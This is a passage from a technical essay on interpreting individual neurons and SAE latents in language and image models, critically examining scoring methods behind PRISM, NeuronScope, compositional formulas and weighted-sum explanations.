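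The essay's best evidence is a set of neurons that seemed to have no short explanation until someone found a better description. An image-model neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars was for years the standard example of polysemanticity. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in Hindustan Times, adds that the neuron fires on pool tables but not on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, which the V-shape description predicts and "cats and cars" doesn't. Another neuron, in a language model, fired on "pr", on strings of apparently random characters in web addresses, and on some Bengali. Cammarata decoded the strings, translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words in both. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes this example and Cammarata's list of reasons why a neuron may appear polysemantic, which starts with bad tools and bad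 explanations and ends with superposition.

In these cases, the neuron got a low rating because the explainer described it wrongly, as the new description shows. We can't tell from them how often this happens.

GPT-2 XL allows a more direct comparison, because the network has not changed since 2023. According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata now puts the share of the network's neurons with a single main meaning at about 70%, based on 500 neurons chosen at random. The 2023 project counted 1.7% as interpretable. Sampling error for 500 neurons is only about four percentage points either way, too small to explain the gap. But the 1.7% is the share of neurons whose explanation captured more than half of the variance in a simulation, while the 70% is a judgment about meaning. A neuron could have one clear meaning and still have a one-sentence explanation that scores 0.4. thezvi makes the same objection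 to comparing the 1.7% with the 90% for Qwen.

If a feature has one strong trigger and several weak ones, a judge who looks mainly at its strongest activations will find "one main job", and an explanation that names only the strong trigger can still score above 0.9. Cammarata acknowledges how much depends on such choices. Counting weaker activations adds more related things to each neuron. For example, one neuron responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines.

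Some of the offshoots are only loosely related. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The essay calls this recursive generalization and counts it as a single function that expanded. Someone reading only the top excerpts might count two triggers, and a simulator given the explanation "the letters 'iy'" would miss "do it yourself". A good explanation has to list both the letters and the phrase, whether they count as one function or two.

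Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Part of that dispute is about the definition. Writing the descriptions down and testing how well they predict activations, including weak ones, could settle the rest.

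### Testing the new descriptions

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many small subnetworks. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. A second model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, and to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

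The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because passages that activate the neuron are much more common in the test than in ordinary text. Suppose half of the test passages activate the neuron and the other half are random. A description that fits all of the first half and 10% of the second has an accuracy of 95%. But if the neuron fires on one passage in 100 in ordinary text, only about 9% of the passages that fit the description activate it. A description as loose as "the word 'stop'" for the "don't stop" neuron could easily pass this test.

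A third test is stricter and resembles the ablation scoring that Bills and colleagues considered the gold standard. Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, measured the damage to the model's predictions, and then replaced the neuron's real activations with simulated ones. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage. This figure is hard to compare with a correlation and covers only a neuron's strong activations, but a vague description could hardly do so well.

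The restriction to strong activations matters less if weak ones do little. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of activations in the selected subnetworks on each token and set the rest to zero, the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by just 2.9%. Oikarinen and Weng had found the opposite tendency in ResNet-50, where the strongest tenth of activations accounted for less than a third of a neuron's effect. But Tigges and colleagues compared neurons with each other on one token, while Oikarinen and Weng compared images for one neuron, so a neuron's moderate activations could be among the strongest in its layer on some tokens.

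Tigges and colleagues also count a neuron's functions differently, by tracing which earlier neurons make it fire and which later neurons use its output, then grouping the cases in which these connections are similar. Most neurons had a single group or one that dominated. This method can group texts that look unrelated, so it finds fewer functions than a reader sorting excerpts by topic would. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already used neurons to trace such connections and found that they give as sparse a set of units as SAEs do.

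In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic (2026) also interpreted neurons by their effects, using the direction each neuron adds to the model's activations. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

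One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model toward the next word "John". Its description in the database that Choi and colleagues built doesn't mention John, although "promotes the name John" is short and covers both cases. Choi and colleagues had noticed "bible" neurons that were active on texts with nothing biblical in them, and wondered whether superposition was the cause. The John neuron, like the alphabet latents, has a short description that is easier to find from its output than from input texts.

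A neuron with two unrelated triggers can therefore belong to the 99% in Shone and Dunlap's count. Their result is about what neurons contribute, so it doesn't contradict the low simulation scores, which measure how well someone can predict a neuron's activity from a description of the text.

In a reply to Goodfire's papers, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. inneratom-ai also found that the model Tigges and colleagues tested keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, when the count includes a subnetwork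 they had left untouched, which processes every token. The reply does not test whether individual neurons have one main job, but inneratom-ai plans a separate labeling study for that.

Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also worries that it may be possible to understand some of what a neuron does without any guarantee of a complete picture. The numbers are relevant to this worry. If 3% of neurons have no known explanation, and these are as common among active neurons as among inactive ones, the largest Gemma 3 model would still depend on about 8,600 unexplained neurons for every token.

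## Giving each cluster of activating texts its own explanation

Sorting a feature's excerpts by theme before explaining them might keep the explainer from leaving triggers out or writing something vague. If pictures of snow are in one pile and pictures of dogs in another, a few words can describe each pile. PRISM and NeuronScope, two systems for language models, take a similar approach and give each feature several explanations.

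### How PRISM sorts and labels the texts

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues introduced PRISM in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. They run 512-token excerpts from C4, a large collection of web pages, through the model and average the feature's activation over each excerpt. They pick 1,000 excerpts evenly spaced between the 99th and 100th percentiles of these averages.

A separate language model turns each excerpt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. The k-means algorithm sorts the 1,000 embeddings into five clusters by placing five centers, then repeatedly assigning each excerpt to the nearest center and moving the centers until the assignments stop changing. For each cluster, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro receives the 20 excerpts with the highest average activation, their most active tokens in brackets, and writes a short label for what they have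 in common.

This sampling fixes a weakness of the older procedure. OpenAI's explainer used only the top five of 60,000 excerpts, or one in 12,000, so a slightly weaker trigger could easily be missing. PRISM samples from the top one in 100. For the feature whose two triggers had average activations of 10 and 9, the sample would include many excerpts with each trigger.

Averaging over the whole excerpt, however, biases the sample toward texts with frequent weak activity and away from texts with a single strong burst. A neuron that reaches 50 on one token and 0 on the rest averages about 0.1, while one that outputs 1 on a quarter of the tokens averages 0.25.

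PRISM also measures how much a feature's labels differ. It computes an embedding $v_i$ for each of the five labels and averages the cosine similarity over all ten pairs:

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i<j}\cos(v_i, v_j)$$

A low average is meant to indicate that the feature is polysemantic. One GPT-2 XL neuron with very mixed labels scored 0.38. The five labels for a Gemma Scope latent all mentioned time and differed only in context, so its average was high.

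### What the test rewards

PRISM scores its labels with newly written texts instead of simulation. Gemini writes ten texts that fit a label, and the researchers compare the feature's average activation on each of them with its average activation on each of 1,000 control texts. The score is an AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen text written for the label activates the feature more than a randomly chosen control text. An irrelevant label should get about 0.5.

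This tests whether the concept in the label activates the feature, but not whether the label covers everything that does. For the latent that fires on Socrates or Los Angeles, the label "Socrates" could score close to 1 without any mention of Los Angeles. The score doesn't fall when a single explanation omits triggers, or rise when a set of five labels covers more of them. The test is therefore poorly suited to PRISM, which is meant to find the triggers that a single explanation misses.

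On 60 neurons from GPT-2 XL, PRISM's labels scored 0.65 on average, barely more than the 0.64 for OpenAI's published explanations. The best of each neuron's five labels averaged 0.85, and this figure is the main basis for Kopf and colleagues' claim that PRISM's descriptions are more accurate.

### The advantage of five attempts

Comparing the best of five labels with a single explanation is unfair to the single explanation. Each AUC here depends on only ten generated texts, so chance affects it a good deal, and picking the highest of five scores selects partly for luck.

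For a label with no connection to the feature, the standard deviation of the AUC with $m$ generated texts and $n$ control texts is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12mn}}.$$

With 10 and 1,000 texts, the standard deviation of a useless label's score is about 0.09. The highest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of five useless labels should score around 0.61 instead of 0.50. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, because the formula treats the ten texts as independent, but texts written for the same label resemble each other.

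As a control, Kopf and colleagues gave each GPT-2 XL neuron five labels that PRISM had written for other neurons. These labels scored 0.52 on average, but the best of each neuron's five averaged 0.65, as high as OpenAI's explanations of the right neuron.

PRISM's best label scores 0.21 higher than OpenAI's explanation. Choosing the best of five raised the borrowed labels' score by 0.13, and subtracting that gain leaves a difference of roughly 0.08.

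We can also estimate how the winning labels would score on ten fresh texts. The gap between the best and the average label implies a standard deviation of about 0.17 for real labels and 0.11 for borrowed ones. If the spread among borrowed labels is all luck, then luck accounts for about 42% of the variance among real labels. On a retest, a winner would lose about 42% of its lead over the average and score about 0.77. This estimate is rough because scores near 1 don't follow a bell curve and some of the differences between borrowed labels would probably recur.

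PRISM scored 0.75 even with only one cluster, and so one label, per neuron. That score involves no selection among labels, and it suggests that most of PRISM's dependable lead over OpenAI's explanations does not come from giving a neuron several explanations. PRISM also uses a newer explainer and more excerpts. It selects excerpts by their average activation, which the test also measures, whereas OpenAI selected them by their single most active token.

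| Clusters | Best label | Average label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

With more clusters, the best label's score improves and the average score gets worse. Kopf and colleagues interpret this as a tradeoff, since finer clusters isolate more specific patterns but also split coherent ones. Chance variation among labels would produce nearly the same gaps between the best and average scores. If label scores had a standard deviation of 0.17 regardless of the number of labels, the expected gaps for 3, 5 and 10 labels would be 0.14, 0.20 and 0.26.

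The average label score fell from 0.75 to 0.65 when PRISM moved from one cluster to five, which suggests that most neurons don't have several separate triggers. If they did, a single label would have to be vague or partial, and separate labels should score better on average. Part of the drop may come from weaker examples, because the top 20 excerpts in a small cluster activate the neuron less strongly than the top 20 overall.

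### A dependence on Gemini

Gemini wrote both the labels and the test texts in these comparisons. When other models wrote the test texts for the same labels, the scores fell.

| Model writing the test texts | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, average | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Phi-4 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

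The fall from 0.85 to 0.58 is more than the slight drop Kopf and colleagues describe. The ranking of the methods, which they emphasize, stays the same only for the best of PRISM's five labels. The average PRISM label scores below OpenAI's explanation with all three of the other models. PRISM's best label leads by 0.04 to 0.11, less than the 0.13 that borrowed labels gained from selection when Gemini wrote the texts. These results don't show that PRISM is better, though selection may matter less with the other models, for which nobody has repeated the borrowed-label control.

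### Weaker results on other features

PRISM's lead also shrinks on other models, and it disappears on SAE latents.

| Features | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, average | Best single-explanation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-2 Small latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

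For Llama, PRISM scored 0.12 higher than the single explanations from Choi and colleagues, but irrelevant labels would also score about 0.12 higher with five attempts instead of one. On Gemma Scope latents, even the best of PRISM's five labels scored lower than the single explanation on Neuronpedia.

The table leaves out a baseline that gave PRISM's own prompt the five most active excerpts without clustering. This baseline would help isolate what clustering adds, but its published results for GPT-2 XL neurons and GPT-2 Small latents are identical, including the 11.86% of features on which the generated texts beat the controls on average. That percentage is 7 out of 59, and Kopf and colleagues tested 59 latents from GPT-2 Small but 60 neurons from GPT-2 XL, so the GPT-2 XL entry looks like a copying error.

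Kopf and colleagues conclude from the low SAE scores that neurons give more reliable interpretations than latents, but the test may cause some of the difference. A latent that fires on a random 0.01% of tokens wouldn't fire at all in about 95% of 512-token texts. If a label misses the latent's trigger, all ten generated texts will often have an activation of exactly zero, as will most of the controls. The published formula counts only the pairs in which the generated text has the strictly higher activation, so a tie counts as a loss instead of half a win. If the code follows the formula, an irrelevant label for a sparse latent scores near 0, not 0.5, and an average of 0.43 needn't mean that the labels were worse than random ones. Ties don't explain why PRISM scored lower than Neuronpedia, which was scored on the same test with only one label per latent.

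### One trigger spread over several topics

PRISM embeds whole excerpts and clusters the embeddings without using the feature's activations. K-means therefore groups excerpts by topic, even if the feature responds to something else they share.

One latent in GPT-2 Small shows how this can go wrong. Three of its labels were:

- financial institutions, people's names and terms from medical scans (0.58)
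- a person's name containing "ib" (0.89)
- the computer company IBM and cystic fibrosis (0.99)

These labels have little in common by topic, but the latent probably has one trigger, the word fragment "ib", which appears in "IBM", "fibrosis" and the name in the second label. K-means put the business text and the medical text in different clusters because their topics differ, and Gemini then described those topics. The instructions had told Gemini to find overarching concepts and not to quote words from the texts, so it was unlikely to answer "the letters 'ib'".

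The V-shape neuron that Cammarata reinterpreted would have the same problem. According to IBTimes UK, it responds to cats, cars, fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. Sorting those pictures by subject would give four clusters with accurate labels, but none of the labels would mention the V shape.

A researcher can check for this by keeping the topic fixed and changing the suspected trigger. For the GPT-2 Small latent, that means writing medical sentences with and without "ib", then doing the same for business. If only the sentences with "ib" activate the latent, the medical and business clusters share a trigger. If medical sentences without "ib" also activate it, the topic matters too.

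The five labels for a Llama neuron were often hardly more alike than five labels taken from different neurons. The neurons may be extremely polysemantic, or the clusters may mostly reflect the variety of text in C4. Comparing the labels can't show which, because a neuron that responds to one trigger in five topics would also get labels as different as the topics.

High scores for several labels don't settle whether a neuron is polysemantic. OpenAI had listed neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but Kopf and colleagues present it as responding to many different concepts. Its labels include numbers and time periods (0.99), personal experiences or opinions (0.98), and indefinite articles before certain nouns (0.99). But a sentence about a holiday "a week ago" fits all three. The control texts come from Cosmopedia, a collection written by another language model, so every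 label would also score highly if the neuron responded to some difference in style between Gemini's texts and Cosmopedia's. Testing this neuron with labels from other neurons would show whether that is happening.

Kopf and colleagues compared PRISM's similarity measure with human judgment. Seven students not otherwise involved in the project read the five clusters for each of eight features, wrote their own labels, and rated how similar those labels were. The GPT-2 XL neuron that PRISM scored at 0.38 got an average rating of 0.40, and two Gemma Scope latents that PRISM classified as monosemantic got 0.90 and 0.80. This is good evidence that the measure captures what people mean by similar labels. The comparison can't validate the clusters, because the students received the excerpts already sorted, and anyone given separate groups of medical and business texts would label them differently.

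### How NeuronScope builds its explanations

NeuronScope, by Liu and colleagues, groups statements about the excerpts instead of the excerpts. GPT-4o drafts long descriptions of what activates a neuron and splits them into statements with one condition each, such as "this neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". An embedding model and the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then group similar statements, and the statement closest to the middle of each group represents that group.

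The last stage refines each of these representatives. In each of up to five rounds, GPT-4o receives the earlier versions with their scores and proposes eight new ones, and the system keeps the best. As in OpenAI's procedure, the score is the Pearson correlation between simulated and actual activations. A Llama model trained for the task simulates the activations.

Liu and colleagues show every stage for neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B. Three drafts described words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", the starts of comments and lines of code, and unfinished or faulty code. The final list has six explanations:

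- isolated symbols such as "#", or oddly placed or empty braces
- the plus sign in records of code changes
- the "#" that starts a Python comment
- code with errors
- unfinished code
- the first character of a comment line

The statements about calculation, one candidate trigger, have disappeared, possibly because HDBSCAN can leave a statement out of every group. Three of the six explanations overlap and seem to describe versions of another trigger, because a "#" that starts a Python comment is often both the first character of a comment line and an isolated symbol.

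### What the gains show

Refinement raised the average score by about 0.05 in each of the four Llama layers tested, by 0.06 to 0.10 in Gemma-2-2B, and by about 0.10 in Qwen3-4B. The final averages ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

The baseline in these comparisons, NeuronScope without its refinement stage, already gives each neuron several explanations. Liu and colleagues print their system's explanations beside the single explanations of Choi and colleagues for five neurons, but they don't score the two against each other. These comparisons therefore show that refining explanations helps, but not that several explanations are better than one.

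Even the benefit of refinement is uncertain, because the best-of-several effect applies here too. The refined explanation is the best of up to 40 new candidates, while the unrefined one is a single attempt. Choi and colleagues found that extra attempts raised scores even without feedback, and NeuronScope's scores level off over its five rounds in much the same way. A fair baseline would be the highest-scoring of 40 versions that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any scores.

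Refinement also chooses between candidate explanations by their scores on held-out texts, and Liu and colleagues don't describe using a separate set of texts for the final measurement. When Choi and colleagues rescored their winning explanations on fresh excerpts, the average change was 0.04. A drop of that size would leave more than half of the gain for Qwen but almost none for Llama. Some refined wording looks tailored to individual texts. One neuron responds to words for sequences and combinations, such as "series" and "succession", but after refinement one of its explanations is about pairing two particular items from a video game.

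### Which texts each explanation has to predict

Liu and colleagues define the score inconsistently. In their problem statement, they divide the activating texts into one subset per trigger and score each explanation on its own subset, but in their appendix they define the score over a whole validation set. The choice of texts greatly affects the score because neither system combines its explanations into one prediction, as a logical formula or weighted sum would.

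Suppose the feature with five equal triggers has five explanations, each describing one trigger perfectly. Each explanation scores 1 when tested only on the texts for its own trigger, but 0.44 when tested on all the texts together.

The two definitions also encourage opposite mistakes. Scoring each explanation only on its own subset favors splitting a feature too finely, because smaller pieces are easier to predict. Smaller pieces score lower when each explanation is tested on all the texts, so a system that refines its explanations by score will tend to broaden them until they overlap.

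NeuronScope groups statements, and Liu and colleagues describe no step that assigns texts to those groups, which suggests they computed the scores on the whole validation set. If so, some of the scores are surprisingly high. Squared scores are shares of the variance. If a neuron's explanations never predict activity on the same tokens, and those tokens are rare, their squared scores can add up to at most slightly more than 1. The average score of $K$ such explanations is then at most about $1/\sqrt{K}$, which is 0.45 for five.

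In layer 5 of Llama, neurons averaged 5.05 explanations and a score of 0.508. In layer 20, they averaged 4.70 explanations and a score of 0.516, where the limit would be about 0.46. Overlapping explanations would be a simple reason for the high scores, and the published examples contain many of them. The averages don't prove this, because neurons with only one or two explanations could raise the average score, and Liu and colleagues don't say how they combine the scores of a neuron's explanations.

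### The Rolla neuron

NeuronScope gives three explanations for neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama: it fires on the token "Rolla", on towns known for an institution or event, and on the name of any town in the world. Rolla, a Missouri town with a university, fits all three. The explanations describe one kind of thing at three levels of generality, so counting them as three meanings is misleading.

The single explanation from Choi and colleagues is more helpful. It lists Corvallis, Fort Collins, Auburn, Rolla, Cookeville, Pullman, Stillwater and Orono, and mentions that a university or other institution often appears nearby. All eight are American university towns, and that three-word phrase would cover the whole list.

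Suppose the neuron fires equally on those eight names and nothing else, each name is equally common, and together they make up 5% of all mentions of towns. The explanation "Rolla" would then score about 0.35, because it covers an eighth of the activity. "Any town" would score about 0.22, because the neuron fires on one town mention in 20. The first explanation is too narrow and the second too broad, but someone who looked only at the scores might think that the neuron had several triggers and that each explanation captured one of them.

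A researcher could test whether the three parts are separate triggers by writing sentences that fit one part but not the others. For example, a sentence about a small town without a university fits only "any town". If that sentence doesn't activate the neuron but Pullman and Orono do, the broadest explanation is wrong. If Pullman and Orono activate the neuron as strongly as Rolla does, the narrowest explanation is unnecessary. Refinement scores each explanation separately and doesn't include this kind of test.

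Several other examples have the same structure. One neuron's three explanations are about the word "traits", the word "common", and explicit references to shared features, all of which concern what the members of a group have in common. Another neuron's three explanations are about word parts in web addresses, brand names made by joining words, and joined words with capital letters inside them, all of which can be described as "words run together".

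The paper's main example of well-separated clusters is neuron 2941 in layer 5. Its clusters are three kinds of odd spelling: ordinary words with altered spelling, letter combinations with no recognizable base word, and unusual runs of vowels or consonants. Each dot in the plot represents a statement by GPT-4o, so the gaps between the groups of dots show differences between the statements. The neuron may still respond to all three kinds of spelling in the same way.

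### What a count of clusters counts

PRISM always makes five clusters, so it can't show how many triggers a feature has. A feature gets five labels whether it has one trigger or forty. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed number of clusters can't guarantee that the labels cover all of a feature's concepts, or even the most important ones.

HDBSCAN chooses the number of groups itself, but this doesn't make NeuronScope's count reliable. With its default settings, the algorithm returns either no groups or at least two. Liu and colleagues report only one setting, a minimum group size of two statements. If they kept the other defaults, a neuron with one trigger could never get a count of one. The average counts for Gemma and Qwen were between 2.2 and 2.5, barely above the minimum of two groups.

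The number of meanings the system reports also depends on how much GPT-4o writes. A useful control would be to run the system on artificial features with exactly one trigger and see how many meanings it reports.

These counts may also be atypical because Liu and colleagues analyzed only the 200 neurons in each layer that were active most often. That is 1.4% of the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Neurons that fire often may well have more triggers than others, or fire in a wider range of contexts.

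Cammarata's estimate that about 70% of GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning may be compatible with five varied labels per neuron, because the number of meanings depends on how finely they are divided. A system that clusters texts or statements would probably report two or three meanings for the "do it yourself" neuron, which Cammarata counts as having one.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports evidence for multiple meanings that doesn't rely on clustering. Even neurons strongly associated with one concept also respond to others, and a neuron's activations for different concepts tend to fall into separate, roughly bell-shaped ranges with little overlap. PRISM and NeuronScope ignore activation strength when they form clusters, so they could use it as an extra check. If texts from two clusters activate a neuron equally strongly, the clusters might share a trigger. But separate ranges wouldn't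 prove that two triggers are unrelated. For example, the formality latent has different typical activations for messages, news articles and contracts, although it tracks only one quantity.

### Clusters of a dense feature

Sorting by topic is most likely to mislead for dense features. For example, the latent that fires on the first 20 tokens of every excerpt has nearly the same average activation on all full-length excerpts, so the top 1% would be close to a random sample of C4. K-means would divide that sample into common web topics, such as recipes, sports and law, and Gemini would write a sensible label for each. The labels would have little in common, so PRISM would rate the latent as highly polysemantic, even though "fires at the start of the text" describes it completely.

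With the formality latent, PRISM would make the opposite mistake. If contracts make up 1% of the corpus, they would fill the sample, and the clusters might be leases, employment contracts and software licenses. The labels would be similar, so PRISM would correctly classify the latent as monosemantic. But the labels would all leave out that news articles activate the latent moderately and casual messages only a little.

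Explaining each cluster separately would produce the most convincing wrong explanations for the latents that Sun and colleagues call context-binding. Clustering by topic groups similar documents, so Gemini's explanations would probably be as specific as when all its excerpts came from one document. If these latents really do activate on a different theme in each document, a label about casinos would fit its cluster well but fail to predict activations on another article about a casino.

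NeuronScope has a related problem with graded features, because it splits every draft into separate conditions. "Fires more strongly the more formal the text is" can't be split without losing the part about degree. A draft that listed contracts, court rulings and news reports would split easily, and NeuronScope would then refine each as a separate trigger. Since Liu and colleagues chose the most frequently active neurons in each layer, some of the meanings they counted may be points on a scale such as formality.

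## Combining several conditions into one prediction

To compare the labels from PRISM or NeuronScope fairly with a single-sentence explanation, a researcher has to combine them into one series of predictions and score it on the same texts. A single sentence gives one prediction per token and loses points both for activity it misses and for activity it wrongly predicts. Five labels give five predictions per token, and scoring each label alone doesn't show how well they would do together.

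### Best part, average and union

Suppose a feature fires equally strongly on two triggers that each occur on 1% of tokens, and an explanation has two parts. A researcher could report the better part's score, the average of the two scores, or the score of their union, where the simulator predicts firing if either part applies.

| What the two parts name | Best part | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
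| One trigger each | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| The same trigger twice | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| One trigger, and something irrelevant on another 1% of tokens | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

The best part scores 0.70 in every row, whatever the other part contains. The average falls when a part is wrong, but it is the same for an explanation that covers both triggers and one that gives the same trigger twice. Only the union gives the complete explanation the same score as a sentence that joins the two triggers with "or".

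Simulators usually predict a strength, so a union has to take the largest of the parts' predictions on each token. The predictions can also be added, which gives a different result where parts overlap. Suppose that one of the three explanations of the Rolla neuron, "towns known for an institution", fits exactly the eight university towns that activate the neuron. That part alone would score 1, but combining it with the other two lowers the score, because neither rule can give less weight to a bad part. The union of all three is "any town", which scores 0.22. Adding them predicts 3 for Rolla, 2 for the other seven university towns and 1 for every other town, which scores about 0.44.

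### Logical formulas

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Mu and Andreas search for logical formulas, such as "cat or dog", that explain a neuron. Oikarinen and Weng describe the method as an extension of Network Dissection, which explains neurons in image models. Network Dissection treats each part of an image as either activating the neuron or not, then looks for the labeled concept that overlaps most with the activating parts. It measures overlap by dividing the number of parts that both contain the concept and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one of these.

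Suppose a neuron is active on 100 image regions. "Cat" applies to 100 regions, 60 of them active, so its overlap is 60/140, or 0.43. "Dog" applies to 50 other regions, 40 of them active, so its overlap is 40/110, or 0.36. "Cat or dog" covers all 100 active regions and 50 inactive ones, so its overlap is 100/150, or 0.67. An "and" can help when an explanation is too broad. For the "don't stop" neuron, "the word 'stop' and a negation before it" is a much better explanation than "the word 'stop'".

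The method's main weakness is that it reduces activations to on or off. Suppose a feature activates at 10 on trigger A and at 2 on trigger B, each on 1% of tokens. "A or B" perfectly matches the tokens where the feature is active if "active" means above 1, but "A" alone does if it means above 5. Network Dissection sets its threshold to keep only the top 0.5% of activations, so a formula fitted this way would tend to leave out weaker triggers.

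Correlation doesn't need a threshold, but it penalizes the complete formula. "A" scores 0.98 on this feature, while "A or B" scores only 0.83, because the simulator predicts the same activation for both triggers. Choosing formulas by simulation score would therefore drop B, a real trigger.

Searching for a formula is also slow, because a vocabulary of 1,000 concepts allows 166 million ways to join three of them with "or", and formulas that use "and" or "not" add more.

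### A formula for each activation range

*Towards a Fuller Understanding of Neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) keeps the formulas but addresses the problem with thresholds. According to Oikarinen and Weng, it divides a neuron's activation range into five buckets and finds a separate formula for each, using 15 concepts per neuron.

A simulator could turn these into one prediction by finding the formula that fits an input and predicting the average activation in that bucket. This could raise scores a lot for dense features. For the feature that fires on 95% of tokens with exponentially distributed strengths, an explanation that only describes where the feature fires can score at most 0.22, however many triggers it lists. An explanation that let the simulator identify the silent tokens and sort the rest correctly into fifths by activation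 strength could score 0.89.

The formality latent would get "contracts" for its top range, "news articles" for the middle and "casual messages" for the bottom, and these would predict its activations well. But a news article that quotes a contract fits two of the formulas, so the simulator needs a further rule for choosing between them. The three formulas also look unrelated, which obscures the single scale that the latent follows. Oikarinen and Weng complain that 15 concepts interacting in complicated ways are hard for a person to understand.

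### Weighted sums

Their own method gives each concept a weight and adds the results. The predicted activation on image $x$ is

$$\hat{a}(x) = \sum_i w_i\,P(c_i \mid x),$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the estimated probability that concept $c_i$ appears in the image. For the feature with activations of 10 and 2, the sum $10A + 2B$ scores 1.

A weighted sum of on/off concepts can also produce a scale. Suppose every text gets 2, edited prose gets 3 more, and a legal contract gets another 4 on top of that. The predictions are then 2 for messages, 5 for news and 9 for contracts, which is exactly how the formality latent behaves. For the latent that mixes position in the sentence with position in the paragraph, the sum of the two positions would score 1, compared with 0.71 for either alone. A union can't express this sum, because both positions matter on almost every token. To handle such latents,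 the method would need a small change, using a measured quantity in place of the probability.

To find the concepts and weights, Oikarinen and Weng first estimate which of 8,438 concepts appear in each image. They use SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, and calibrate its scores against human labels. On 70% of the images, they fit a regression that predicts the neuron's activation from the concepts, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Then they build the explanation one concept at a time:

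1. Take the ten remaining concepts with the largest weights, and try adding each to the explanation.
2. Refit the weights each time, and measure the correlation on a separate 10% of the images.
3. Keep the best addition if it raises the correlation by more than 0.02.
4. Stop when no addition does, or when there are ten concepts.

They score the result on the remaining 20% of the images, using a different SigLIP model as the simulator. The single labels in the table below come from CLIP-Dissect, the best of the single-label methods tested. It looks for a concept that fits the 100 images that activate a neuron most.

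| Image model | Single label | Weighted sum | Concepts per sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 4.68 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 4.25 |
| VGG-16 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 6.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 1.82 |
| ViT-L/32 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.51 |

The scores at least double, but extra concepts can't be the only reason. In the two ViT models, the sums contain fewer than two concepts on average, yet ViT-L/32 shows the largest relative gain. The regression also chooses concepts differently, by fitting activations over all the images, which is what the test measures, while CLIP-Dissect fits only the top 100. A fairer baseline would be the best single concept chosen by regression.

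Some of the lead also comes from using related models as explainer and simulator. With a simulator from another family, the weighted sums' score on ResNet-50 fell from 0.38 to 0.30, while CLIP-Dissect's fell only from 0.19 to 0.17. The weighted sums still led, but when Oikarinen and Weng replaced a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones, the sums recovered only 7% of the neuron's effect on the classifier's loss, compared with 2% for the best single labels.

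These results are all for image models. Each image needs one estimate per concept, and SigLIP can reuse its encoding of the image for every new concept, so the procedure takes about four seconds per neuron. A language-model version would need an estimate for every concept on every token in context. A simulator like OpenAI's would have to process the texts again for each concept. The approach should otherwise carry over, and weights are well suited to describing language-model neurons that respond to different concepts at different strengths.

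### Why a high score does not show one meaning

Zhang and Wang object that an explanation listing five triggers can score as well as an explanation listing one. This objection fully applies to a method that combines conditions successfully, because such a method will give many polysemantic features high scores.

They make the point precisely by defining an explanation's value as a difference. Let $s$ be any measure of how well predictions match a feature's real behavior $y$ on new inputs $z$. The value of explanation $e$ is

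$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[s(p_e(z), y(z))\big] - \mathbb{E}_z\big[s(p_0(z), y(z))\big],$$

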